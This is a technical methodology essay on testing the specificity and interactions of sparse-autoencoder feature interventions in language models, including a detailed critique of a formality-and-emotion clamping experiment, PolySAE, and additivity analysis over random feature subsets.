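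The chosen features moved their target logits by medians of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the neighbours, and had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs. This is good evidence that removing an arbitrary active feature doesn't move the target token, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret.

The size of an ablation is the feature's strength times the length of its decoder direction. Liu and Deng report matching only the length between each chosen feature and its neighbour. They tested each chosen feature on the prompt where it was strongest, while the neighbour only had to be active on that prompt, so ablating the chosen feature probably made a larger change.

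KL divergence gives a rough check on how much of the difference between the chosen features and the neighbours could come from strength alone. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the median divergence was 0.023 for the chosen features and 0.0002 for the neighbours, a ratio of about 115. Divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so the chosen features could have produced this ratio just by being about eleven times as strong. Their effect on the target logit was 21 times as large, so a factor of about two would remain after allowing for strength. The same calculation leaves a factor of about eight in layer 40. Even under the pessimistic assumption that strength explains the whole difference in divergence, some of the effect would be specific to the chosen features, but much less than the raw medians suggest.

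The comparison also always measures the effect on the chosen feature's target token, so it would miss an equally large effect of the neighbour on some other token. A fairer test ablates each feature separately and measures the effect on both features' target tokens. If each ablation mainly affects that feature's own token, neither a difference in the features' overall strength nor one token being easier to move can explain the pattern. *Case Study*, an online checklist of the evidence for SAE features, notes that even the best-studied features lack such comparisons.

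Matching can also exclude part of the sample. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, only 51 of the 100 chosen features had a suitable neighbour, so the result for that layer applies only to those 51.

### Inactive and insensitive features

Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, so it can reveal a bug but doesn't test specificity. Steering along an inactive feature's direction does change the activation, so it serves the same purpose as the control that uses other decoder directions.

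Comparing the target with an insensitive feature, one that barely affects the output when clamped, shows that clamping doesn't always move the logits. But if the experimenter chooses the control because it had no effect, that choice determines the result of the comparison.

Insensitive features are also easy to find. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) amplified individual features from 90 SAEs and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Many of the changes were close to zero, so a target feature can easily have a larger effect than one of these features. It is better to sample control features at random from those with a similar strength and report all of them, including any with a larger effect than the target.

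### Words and facts that should stay the same

An experimenter can also keep the intervention the same and measure its effect on unrelated words. If clamping the France feature raises "Paris" relative to "Rome", it should not raise "Tuesday" relative to "Friday" by a similar amount. This check helps rule out a general disturbance of the output.

The control words need starting logits similar to those of the target words. Suppose an intervention only lengthens the final vector, so that normalisation shrinks every logit's distance from the average by 10%. A word that started 10 logits above the average loses 1, while a word 2 above it loses 0.2. The intervention then seems to target the more likely word specifically, even though it shrank both distances by the same proportion.

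RAVEL tests whether an edit to one fact about an entity leaves its other facts unchanged. For example, an edit that makes the model place Paris in Japan should not change its answers about the city's language and continent. This is a demanding control because all three facts belong to the same city. However, if later layers use the country to work out the language, an edit specific to the country could change the language too and be penalised for it.

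The number of edited features also matters. In the tests by Hoang and colleagues, the RAVEL procedure selected 12,900 of the roughly 65,000 features in the ReLU SAE. A good score for a set containing a fifth of the SAE's features provides little evidence about any one of them.

Controls inside the model cannot replace controls on the output. When Zhang and Marin-Llobet moved activations from one timer value to another, a linear decoder recovered the intended new value in 94.2% of cases, compared with 6.6% after random moves of the same length. Despite this high specificity in the decoder's results, the move they tested on the output had no consistent effect of its own.

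Damage to unrelated abilities is another sign that an effect is not specific to the feature. In the one case that met all of Lee and colleagues' criteria, suppressing the feature changed accuracy on three sets of unrelated questions by at most one percentage point. In two of the cases that failed, accuracy fell by 12 to 34 points, so general damage probably explains much of the apparent suppression in those two cases.

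### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A comparison between features from one SAE can't show whether training found directions that the model itself uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated this by restricting what SAEs could learn. They used three versions:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
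- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- Frozen encoder: the vectors that determine when features activate stay random, while the activation threshold and the decoder can learn.

The restricted SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones on the standard tests.

| Test | Fully trained | With random parts |
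|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Ease of interpretation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts in RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also trained ordinary SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well with mostly the wrong features.

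These results weaken any argument that uses successful steering as evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. But the restricted SAEs were only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction, far above the 0.02 expected by chance in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. An editing test that selects many features at once is also easy to pass. A set of 2,304 random directions will almost certainly span the whole space, so a large enough set can produce any edit.

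This criticism does not affect measurements of individual vectors. If adding a vector raises the logit of "Paris", it does so whether the vector came from a trained SAE or a random number generator. Whether the effects of two vectors add also doesn't depend on where the vectors came from. The evidence is weaker for the claim that the model uses these vectors as features. To support that claim, an experimenter could repeat the whole procedure, including the search for promising features, on an SAE with a random decoder. If the claim is true, the trained SAE's features should produce larger or more specific effects than those of the random-decoder SAE.

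### An interaction needs an interaction as its control

If clamping two features together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, the control has to be another pair of changes, tested on the same prompts in the same 2×2 design, so that it has its own interaction contrast. Showing that a single random direction has little effect doesn't test whether the interaction is specific to those features, because any two large changes might interact.

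The joint changes should match in length too. Their length depends on the angle between the two directions, so matching each direction separately isn't enough. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) added three features whose directions had length 1 and were almost perpendicular. Their sum had length 1.789, so a coefficient of 10 changed the activation by 17.9 units, compared with 10 for one feature. The joint intervention had a distinct effect in all three models when the coefficients matched, but the evidence was only partial when the total lengths matched. Some of the apparent advantage of combining features may therefore have come from making a larger change.

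Random pairs have another weakness, because they may not affect the chosen readout at all. Suppose the final vector has length 10 just before normalisation, and an experimenter adds two changes of length 10 that are perpendicular to it and to each other. The vector's length becomes 14.1 with one change and 17.3 with both. If the logit difference starts at 0 and each change would add 2 to it without the rescaling, the results are

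$$\text{one change: } 2 \times \frac{10}{14.1} = 1.41 \qquad \text{both changes: } 4 \times \frac{10}{17.3} = 2.31$$

The interaction contrast is 2.31 − 1.41 − 1.41, or about −0.5, and it comes entirely from normalisation. A random pair of the same length that doesn't move this logit difference would have a contrast of 0. The experimenter might then conclude that the two features interact in some special way, when any two changes with similar separate effects would interact the same way. A good set of control pairs therefore includes some whose separate effects are about as large as those of the target pair.

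The experimenter should then test the difference between the target and control interactions. Suppose the target pair has an average contrast of 0.5 across 25 prompts and the control pair has 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.2. The target contrast is significant (t = 2.5, p = 0.02) and the control contrast isn't (t = 1.5, p = 0.15). But their difference is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.28 if the two estimates are independent, so t is 0.7 and there is little evidence that the target pair interacts more than the control pair.

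An experimenter who runs the target and control pairs on the same prompts can subtract the average control contrast from the target contrast for each prompt, then test whether the mean of these differences is zero. This is a better test because prompts that make all pairs interact strongly add less noise.

### Choosing features without inflating their effects

An SAE has thousands of features, and experimenters tend to study those that seem to have the largest effects. If they measure the effects again on the same prompts, the results will be too large on average, because the selection favours features whose effects were exaggerated by noise.

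Suppose an experimenter tests 7,500 features, none of which has an average effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1 logits. The largest estimate will typically be about 0.38 logits, but the expected estimate for that same feature on new prompts is 0. At the usual 5% significance level, about 375 of the 7,500 features will look significant by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests:

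$$\frac{0.05}{7{,}500} \approx 0.0000067$$

In a large sample, a feature's p-value falls below this threshold when its t value is at least about 4.5, compared with about 2 for a single test. The correction keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. With the sign-flipping test, the smallest possible two-sided p-value for $n$ prompts is $2/2^n$, so at least 19 prompts are needed to reach the threshold. Testing all pairs of the 7,500 features requires about 28 million tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0000000018.

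Holm's method is slightly less strict but gives the same guarantee. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/7,500, the next with 0.05/7,499, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* uses this method. At one steering strength, the 95% confidence intervals for both steering directions excluded zero, but the corrected p-values were 0.0549, so the effects were no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

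The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more useful when an experimenter wants a list of promising features and can tolerate some false positives. It is designed to keep the expected share of false positives on the list below a chosen level, such as 5%. If 100 of the 7,500 features pass, the p-value threshold is 100 × 0.05/7,500, or about 0.00067.

It is often easier to use one set of prompts to choose features and another to test them. If experimenters pick the ten features that do best on the first set, they need to correct for only ten tests on the second, at a threshold of 0.005. The new prompts should differ in more than a name or a number, because two sets that use the same sentence template can share its peculiarities.

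The experimenter also has to choose the steering strength separately from the final test. Wang and colleagues used five instructions to choose a strength for each feature and another five to measure its performance. They report that choosing features by their effect on the model's confidence improved steering by 52.52% over the best earlier method. But they also compared several groups of features and kept the best group for each SAE, which can exaggerate the improvement unless the final score comes from data not used to choose the group.

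Testing on new prompts removes the inflation caused by chance, but not a bias in the selection rule. Lee and colleagues chose features on one set of patient details and tested them on another, but they used log-probability both to select features and as one of the outcomes. A feature that lowers the probability of any answer by damaging the model will pass both stages. They acknowledge that this is partly circular. One remedy is to select the control directions in the same way. If the target is the best of 7,500 features, the control should be the best of 7,500 random directions on the same prompts, and the two should then be compared on new prompts.

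Lee and colleagues ran a second study with features chosen by how often they were active just before the personal details. In cases with a measurable difference between prompts that had the real details and prompts with substitutes, 146 of the 150 features looked no different from random directions. But the test was insensitive, because it compared how much of the difference remained after each ablation and counted any ratio between 0.5 and 2 as indistinguishable. If a feature removed 40% of the difference and a random direction removed none, the ratio would be 0.6 and the feature would still count as no different from random.

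### Do discovery scores predict the effects of interventions?

Researchers often look for features whose activity tracks the output across ordinary prompts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain why this can fail in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Suppose two features always have the same strength and the output depends only on the second. Both correlate perfectly with the output, so correlations across these prompts can't distinguish them, even though changing the first has no effect on the output.

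For a particular edit, Guo and colleagues calculate an attribution, which estimates the edit's effect from the local slope of the output. If $F$ is the output and $\Delta h$ is the change to the activation, the attribution is

$$A = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta h \cdot \nabla F(h)\bigr]$$

where $\nabla F(h)$ is the gradient of the output at the current activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts. For an ablation at one token, $\Delta h = -z_i d_i$. One backward pass per prompt, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, is enough to score every feature in the SAE.

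One study compared attributions with linear probes, which here fit a straight line that predicts the output from the activation's component along a feature's direction. The experiments used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming capitals, copying and arithmetic. The study used 7,063 prompts to choose features and another 1,755 for most of the evaluation. For features selected by a statistical importance test, the median attribution was 2.8 to 4.6% as large as the probe's slope. Predicting the effect of steering from that slope would therefore typically have given a value 20 to 35 times too large.

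The attributions predicted the effects of small interventions well. For steps of a quarter of a standard deviation, the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was almost exactly 1 in every model. The attributions still usually had the right sign when the step was as large as the feature's maximum strength. At five times the maximum, the measured effect of most features differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted value.

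For ablations with a non-zero effect, attribution predicted the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases and the probes in 17 to 35%. The probes scored below chance partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. They read only the final token, so they predicted no effect for features that were active only at earlier tokens, even when ablating those features had an effect. A probe that read every position would avoid many of these zeros, but Guo and colleagues found that probes using averages over positions still overestimated the effects in aggregate.

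Attribution also helped to choose features. It ranked the feature with the largest measured steering effect first in 16 of 28 comparisons, while the importance test did so in three and the probe's slope in one. In every model and task, sets of features chosen by attribution had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe slope. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the importance test in three of the four models. Guo and colleagues report that they planned the single-feature ablations in advance. They added the comparison of feature sets to their plan after seeing the overall results but before running it, so it is somewhat weaker evidence.

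*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) supports the same approach on a different task, controlling a model's reasoning strategy. The share of features that successfully controlled the strategy was 28% higher when researchers chose them by their effects on logits than when they used a score based on activations. Interpretability is also a poor substitute for measuring a feature's effects. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.30 between an SAE's interpretability and its steering performance.

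A direction that disrupts the model's outputs in general can also have a steep slope for the chosen output, so a large attribution doesn't show that an effect is specific. Attribution is best used to shortlist features, which the experimenter then tests with real interventions, new prompts and matched controls.

It also can't find interactions. The attribution of two edits at the same layer and token is always the sum of their separate attributions, because the formula is linear in $\Delta h$. For small changes $s$ and $t$ along two decoder directions, the interaction contrast on one prompt is approximately

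$$I \approx s\,t\; d_1^\top \nabla^2 F(h)\, d_2$$

where $\nabla^2 F(h)$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope along one direction changes as the activation moves along the other. Two features can therefore both have an attribution of zero and still have a large joint effect, and a search that ranks features one at a time would miss them.

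## The formality and emotion experiment

Ranking features one at a time can miss pairs that matter only in combination. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) built a tool that looks for combinations directly, then ran a clamping experiment and reported a significant interaction between formality and emotion. The experiment used several clamp values, four groups of words, an ANOVA and two controls. But he clamped one feature at a time, so the interaction is between properties of the output words.

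### Looking for combinations in the SAE's error

Claflin hypothesizes that the same activation vectors hold information about both which concepts are present and how those concepts combine. In his example, "surprise" produces joy when combined with "birthday" and anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". An ordinary SAE rewrites the activation as a sum of features, with no term for combinations. It can give a common combination its own feature or leave it in the reconstruction error, which is where Claflin looked.

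He worked with OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and text from Wikipedia. The pipeline has three parts:

1. An SAE with 50,000 features, trained on activations from layer 16, in the middle of the model. It explained 86.4% of the variance.
2. A neural factorization machine, which predicts the SAE's error from the strengths of its features. One part of the prediction is a weighted sum of the strengths, and the other uses products of pairs of strengths.
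3. A second SAE with 7,500 features, trained on a vector inside the pairwise part of the factorization machine.

With 50,000 features there are about 1.25 billion pairs, far too many to give each its own weights. A factorization machine avoids this by giving each feature $i$ a vector $v_i$, here with 300 entries, and multiplying two features' vectors entry by entry to get the weights for the pair. The sum over all pairs then has a shortcut, in which the squares are also entry by entry:

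$$\sum_{i<j} (v_i z_i)(v_j z_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\bigl(\textstyle\sum_i v_i z_i\bigr)^2 - \textstyle\sum_i (v_i z_i)^2\Bigr]$$

Squaring the sum gives the product of each pair twice, plus the square of each feature's term. Subtracting those squares and halving the rest leaves each product once. If two features contribute 2 and 3 to an entry, the result is (25 − 13)/2 = 6, which is 2 × 3.

The formula in the paper applies the ½ only to the first term, which would give 12.5 − 13 = −0.5. This is probably a misplaced bracket. If the code had the same mistake, the pairwise part would also be nonzero when only one feature is active, because that feature's square would no longer cancel.

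The factorization machine passes the pairwise vector through a small network containing a ReLU, and the second SAE reads the vector just before the ReLU. Each feature of the second SAE therefore draws on a mixture of many products and isn't tied to one particular pair. Claflin acknowledges that the design also mixes combinations of two, three, four or more features.

When the first SAE kept only its 250 strongest features on each token, the factorization machine cut its error by 23.4% on held-out text. The weighted sum accounted for 95.5% of the size of the correction and the pairwise part for 4.5%. The weighted sum doesn't involve combinations at all. If $w_i$ is its weight vector for feature $i$, then

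$$\sum_i z_i\, d_i + \sum_i z_i\, w_i = \sum_i z_i\,(d_i + w_i)$$

so, apart from a constant, it only adjusts the SAE's decoder directions. A decoder that was already the best linear fit for those 250 strengths would have left it nothing to improve. The large share for the weighted sum also fits with *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which attributes part of SAE error to linear features that the SAE hasn't learned yet and part to something non-linear. Claflin's evidence for combinations has to come from the remaining 4.5%.

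### Clamping feature 4022

To find features, Claflin had Google's Gemini model write texts that were formal or informal, and emotional or neutral. In the first SAE, he picked feature 21607 for emotion and feature 21781 for formality because they differed most between texts with and without the relevant property. In the second SAE, he ran an ANOVA on each feature's strength across the four kinds of text. Feature 4022 had the highest F-statistic, 26.72, with a p-value of 2.85 × 10⁻⁹.

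These two numbers fit a test with 3 and 36 degrees of freedom, which would mean 40 texts in four groups. A test with three degrees of freedom checks whether any of the four averages differ, whereas a test for an interaction in a 2×2 design would have only one. A feature that responded to formality and ignored emotion could easily produce an F of 26.72, so the result doesn't show that feature 4022 responds to the combination.

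He then clamped feature 4022 at −4, −1, 0, 1 and 4 times its strength and recorded the change in the logits of four groups of words, which Gemini had also generated:

| | Low emotion | High emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | perhaps, therefore, consequently | profoundly, devastated, extraordinary |
| Casual | yeah, basically, whatever | totally, literally, absolutely |

An ANOVA on the changes gave F = 5.06 and p = 0.027 for the interaction between the words' formality and their emotion. Claflin attributes the interaction to the casual, high-emotion words, which moved in the opposite direction from the others. He also reports p-values and effect sizes at three of the clamps. The last two columns of this table are not in the paper. They are based on the assumptions that "1×" is the feature's natural strength and that the effect is proportional to the change from that strength, at 0.00014 per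 unit.

| Clamp | p-value | Reported size | Change from natural strength | Proportional prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4× | 0.0273 | 0.0007 | −5 | 0.00070 |
| 0× | 0.0257 | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.00014 |
| 4× | 0.0397 | 0.0004 | +3 | 0.00042 |

Clamping a feature to zero ablates it, which changes the feature unless it was already inactive, so a significant result at zero can reflect a real effect of the intervention. The clamp at 1× would test for a spurious effect, because every change there should be zero. Claflin (2025) labelled the plotted values as logits in an earlier version of *Feature Integration Spaces*, but the published version labels them as differences from the baseline. The distinction matters because raw logits could differ between word groups in this way without any clamping.

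Rounded to one digit, the proportional predictions match all three reported sizes. Three rounded numbers can't establish that the relationship is linear, but they show no sign of a curve. Proportionality would also explain why the p-values are so similar. The F test compares the interaction with the scatter between words. If a larger clamp multiplies every word's change by the same factor, both grow together and F stays the same. The p-values aren't identical, so the response probably isn't perfectly proportional, but the three tests are still far from independent and are close to one test repeated three times.

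The effects are tiny. The paper gives no unit for them, but if they are logits, the largest multiplies the odds by 1.0007. An effect this small is unsurprising for one feature in a path that supplies 4.5% of a correction to the SAE's error, but no reader could notice it in the model's text. It is also far below bfloat16's rounding error, so measuring it reliably takes higher precision.

### Why one clamped feature is not enough

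Claflin's caption describes the plots as "showcasing how the two features nonlinearly combine". But a completely linear model could produce the same kind of result, as it could in any experiment that crosses word properties. For example, if only the unembedding comes after the edit, direction 1 could raise the logits of casual, high-emotion words by 1 and leave the other groups unchanged, while direction 2 raises the logits of all formal words by 1.

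| Word group | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, low emotion | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Formal, high emotion | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Casual, low emotion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Casual, high emotion | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction between word properties | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Direction 1 has an interaction of 1 between formality and emotion (1 − 0 − 0 + 0), which would be highly significant in an ANOVA on enough words. Yet for every word group, the combined effect of the two directions is exactly the sum of their separate effects.

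As well as finding an interaction where the features' effects add, Claflin's test could miss one where they don't. Suppose two features have strengths $p$ and $q$, and together they raise every formal word's logit by $p \times q$ and leave casual words' logits unchanged. The effects of changing the two features then interact strongly. But the formal words' logits all rise by the same amount whether or not the words are emotional, so the interaction between word properties is zero.

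The same problem affects his first control. When he clamped the factorization machine's linear part instead of feature 4022, he found no interaction between the word groups, which he considers unsurprising for a linear component. But direction 1 in the table is also linear, and it has such an interaction. The null result is evidence about which words the linear part promotes, but it doesn't distinguish linear from non-linear effects.

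A better argument for Claflin's conclusion is based on where feature 4022 comes from. If the bracket is just a misprint, the pairwise part of the factorization machine contains only products of features, so feature 4022 must reflect some combination of features. Clamping feature 4022 changes the logits, so that combination seems to matter for the output.

This argument has two gaps. First, nobody has shown which combination is involved. Feature 4022 draws on many pairs, and the ANOVA that selected it didn't isolate the combination of formality and emotion. Claflin also looked at the text that most strongly activated features of the second SAE, and kept finding words like "that" and closing brackets instead of a recognisable meaning.

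The other is that the products are part of the factorization machine Claflin added, not OpenLLaMA. They help predict the SAE's error, but they might do so by correcting mistakes in the SAE's encoder. Suppose the model adds formality and emotion exactly, but the encoder underestimates formality whenever emotion is strong. A product of the two strengths would then improve the reconstruction, even though the model's activation contains no such product.

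### The words, the p-values and the second control

All three casual, high-emotion words are intensifying adverbs. The formal, high-emotion group has one, "profoundly", alongside "devastated" and "extraordinary". A feature that made intensifiers less likely could produce much of the reported pattern even if it were unrelated to formality. "Absolutely" also isn't especially casual. Long words such as "consequently" may be split into several tokens, in which case the next-token logit covers only the first token.

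The reported p-value of 0.027 doesn't fit the printed word lists. Twelve words in four groups leave eight degrees of freedom for error, which with F = 5.06 would give p = 0.055. Getting p = 0.027 from that F would take roughly 70 to 110 degrees of freedom for error. The printed words may be only examples from longer lists, or the analysis may have counted each word once per prompt. Twelve words on eight prompts, for example, would give 92 degrees of freedom. If the analysis did count words this way, it treated repeated measurements of the same words as independent, and the p-value is probably too small. The paper reports neither the degrees of freedom nor the number of prompts.

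Claflin didn't correct for multiple tests. A Bonferroni correction for three clamps lowers the threshold to 0.0167, and all three p-values are above it. This correction is too strict for tests that overlap so heavily, and it would be fairer to count them as one result with a p-value of about 0.03. But he also ran the test on at least one other feature, number 1113. Even a correction for two tests lowers the threshold to 0.025, slightly below the smallest p-value, 0.0257.

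Feature 1113 was the second control. Its strength hardly differed between the four kinds of text (F = 0.022, p = 0.996), and every clamp gave p-values above 0.18. Claflin chose it by its response to the input and not by its effect on the output, which is the right way to choose a control. The result shows that not every feature in the second SAE has the word pattern. But he didn't test the difference between the two features, and one comparison can't show how unusual feature 4022 is. If the word groups were arbitrary, about one feature in twenty would pass at p < 0.05. Clamping every active feature of the second SAE and ranking them by F would show how unusual feature 4022 is, without any new training.

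Claflin describes these checks as not exhaustive and claims only that they indicate "some specificity". He selected feature 4022 by its response to texts and then measured its effect on the logits, so he can't have inflated the effect by selecting on the outcome itself. He ran everything on a single consumer graphics card, and the model's behaviour was unreliable even when he used only the first SAE, which would make any experiment on its output harder. The evidence modestly supports the claim that clamping feature 4022 has a slightly different effect on casual, emotional words than on other words. Neither version of the paper reports a run in which he clamped the formality and emotion features together, so the claim about two features combining remains untested.

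### A crossed version of the experiment

Most of what a better test needs already exists, including the two features. An experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Choose about 100 prompts that could continue in a formal or a casual tone, and in an emotional or a neutral one.
2. Run each prompt four times: unchanged, with feature 21781 (formality) raised, with feature 21607 (emotion) raised, and with both raised. Add the decoder directions to the original activation, so that the SAE's error stays in place.
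3. Read the logits of much longer word lists, with the groups matched for part of speech, number of tokens and starting logits.
4. Compute the interaction contrast between the two interventions for each prompt, with the mean logit of formal, emotional words minus that of casual, neutral words as the readout.
5. Decide in advance how large a contrast would matter, such as 0.1 logits, and run the same design on control pairs whose separate effects are about as large.

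The word groups are still useful in this design. If formality and emotion combine as Claflin proposes, raising both features should give formal, emotional words an extra boost that the other three groups don't get. An experimenter can test this by comparing the contrast across the four groups. An equal extra boost for all four would suggest a more general cause, and it would cancel out of the logit difference.

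Any contrast in these runs comes from the layers after layer 16, so the runs don't test whether the factorization machine has found a combination stored at layer 16. To test that, the experimenter can replace the activation with the full reconstruction from the SAE and the factorization machine, then repeat the four runs twice, once with the pairwise part recalculated after each edit and once with it frozen at its value from the unchanged run.

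Suppose the logit differences are 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.3 with the pairwise part frozen, and 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.6 when it recalculates. The contrasts are 0.1 and 0.4, so the pairwise part adds 0.3. If freezing only feature 4022 lowers the contrast from 0.4 to 0.2, that feature accounts for two-thirds of the increase. Freezing feature 1113 instead should make little difference.

Even this result would describe only OpenLLaMA with a factorization machine attached. To test whether it holds for the original model, the experimenter could run that model on new texts that are both formal and emotional, and subtract the pairwise part's contribution from its activations. If the model stores the combination there, this should reduce the probability of formal, emotional words more than subtracting an unrelated vector of the same length would.

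### PolySAE and the difference between reconstruction and output

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, put combinations into the SAE itself. Their encoder is the usual one, but the decoder also has terms for pairs and triples of features:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i\, a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, c_{ijk}$$

Here $a_i$ is the vector for a single feature, $b_{ij}$ the vector for a pair and $c_{ijk}$ the vector for a triple. Setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero gives an ordinary SAE. The method builds the pair and triple vectors from a small number of shared directions, typically 64, which adds only about 3% to the size of the SAE for GPT-2 Small. In one example, features for "star" and "coffee" are both active on text about Starbucks, and the pair vector can represent the company. An ordinary SAE would need a separate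 feature for it.

The sums include the cases where $i = j$, so a feature's own square and cube also enter the decoder. Doubling one feature's strength then more than doubles some parts of its contribution, so even the change to the activation is not proportional to the change in strength.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma-2-2B, using three types of SAE. PolySAE's extra terms didn't improve reconstruction overall. The error was lower in 3 of the 12 comparisons, equal in 2 and higher in 7. PolySAE becomes an ordinary SAE when two numbers are set to zero, so the higher errors are probably due to training rather than a limit of the design.

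The improvement was in probing, where classifiers that used a single feature to recognise properties such as a text's language or topic scored about eight points higher on average, on a scale of 100. Koromilas and colleagues also checked whether the pair terms only reflect which features tend to occur together. In GPT-2 Small, the size of a pair's term had almost no correlation with how often the two features were active on the same token (0.06), whereas the covariance of features in an ordinary SAE had a correlation of 0.82. This makes it less likely that the pair terms only reflect co-occurrence, but it doesn't show that they affect the next token.

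Koromilas and colleagues add in their ICML abstract that steering along the learned interaction directions moves the output towards the combined meaning. This is more relevant because it shows that later layers respond to those directions. But adding a pair's vector to the activation is a single intervention, like clamping feature 4022. The steering can succeed even if the separate effects of raising "star" and "coffee" on the logits are perfectly additive.

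A crossed experiment on PolySAE features would also need careful interpretation. Suppose two features start at zero and the experimenter raises them to $s$ and $t$. Leaving the triple terms aside, the joint change to the activation differs from the sum of the separate changes by

$$2\lambda_2\, s\,t\; b_{ij}$$

The factor of 2 appears because the sum counts each pair in both orders. The edits already interact in the activation, so they could have non-additive effects on the logits even if everything after that layer were affine. In that case, the effects would add exactly with an ordinary SAE on the same layer. Whether two features' effects are additive therefore depends partly on the decoder, so a report of an interaction needs to specify the decoder.

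Two features can interact in the output even when pair terms don't improve the reconstruction, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the activation is exactly $p\,d_1 + q\,d_2$, and a later MLP computes $p \times q$. An ordinary SAE can reconstruct this activation perfectly, so adding pair terms can't improve the reconstruction, yet the two features interact in the output. Now suppose the activation is $p\,d_1 + q\,d_2 + pq\,v$, but no later layer uses the direction $v$, and the output is $p + q$. Pair terms would improve the reconstruction, but the features' effects on the output would be additive.

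In a later version of his method, Claflin trained the SAE and the factorization machine together, which lowered the reconstruction error by 41.3% compared with an SAE alone. His one result closer to the output is the KL divergence of the model's predictions from the originals after he replaced each real activation with its reconstruction. The factorization machine's linear part alone reduced this divergence by 50.9%, its non-linear part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%.

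Claflin emphasises that the non-linear part achieves about a sixth of the total improvement with only 3% of the parameters. That is true when it is used alone, but adding it to the linear part gains just one percentage point. Claflin acknowledges that the two gains largely overlap and suggests that most of the computation on features may be lower-order.

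## Changing many features: how much of the response is additive

Testing every combination of 16 features (a full factorial design) takes 65,536 runs for one prompt and over 65 million for 1,000 prompts. Experimenters can avoid nearly all of these runs by testing a random sample of the combinations and fitting a simple model to the results.

### Random subsets instead of every combination

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tried this on image classifiers. For each image, they switched off a random 5 or 10% of a network's filters, which are small pattern detectors, at least 50,000 times. Each time, they recorded the difference between the logit of the correct class and the highest logit among the other classes. They then used linear regression to give each filter a score, and used sums of these scores to predict the difference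 when they switched off new random sets.

The additive model's predictions had an average correlation with the results of 0.74 in a network with 2,306 filters and 0.65 in one with 22,720. The model therefore explained roughly 40% of the variation in the larger network (0.65² ≈ 0.42). Adding up scores from switching off one filter at a time gave a correlation of only 0.34 in that network. Both methods add up scores, so the difference comes from how they obtained the scores.

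Ma and colleagues use random subsets to study SAE features. For each prompt, they do the following:

1. Take the 16 features with the highest strengths at one layer and one token.
2. Draw 384 random subsets, in which each feature stays or goes with equal probability.
3. For each subset, subtract the contributions of the missing features from the activation, leave everything else in place, and read the output.
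4. Fit an additive model to 256 of the results.
5. Fit a pairwise model to the same 256 results.
6. Use both models to predict the other 128.

If $g(S)$ is the output when the model keeps the features in subset $S$, the additive model is

$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

The additive model has 17 coefficients, one for each of the 16 features and a constant. The pairwise model adds a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs of features, which applies only when both features are in the subset. With 137 coefficients and 256 results, the pairwise model could easily overfit those subsets, so the test on unseen subsets is essential.

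### The additivity residual is an analysis of variance

The additivity residual is the share of the variation in $g$ that the best additive model leaves unexplained:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_a\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(g(S) - a(S))^2\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(g(S)\bigr)}$$

The minimum is over all additive models $a$, and the average is over all subsets. A value of 0 means the effects add exactly, and a value of 1 means the best additive model predicts no better than a constant. $\mathrm{SAR}_2$ is the same quantity for the best pairwise model.

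A theorem of Ma and colleagues connects this definition to interactions. Let $u_i$ be 1 if the model keeps feature $i$ and −1 if it doesn't. Any response to the 65,536 subsets is then a constant plus a weighted sum of products of the $u_i$, with one product for each group of features $B$:

$$g(S) = c_\emptyset + \sum_{B} c_B \prod_{i \in B} u_i$$

When all subsets are equally likely, any two different products are uncorrelated, so the variance of $g$ is the sum of the squared weights $c_B^2$. An additive model can reproduce only the terms with one feature. The additivity residual is therefore the sum of $c_B^2$ over groups of two or more features, divided by the sum over all groups.

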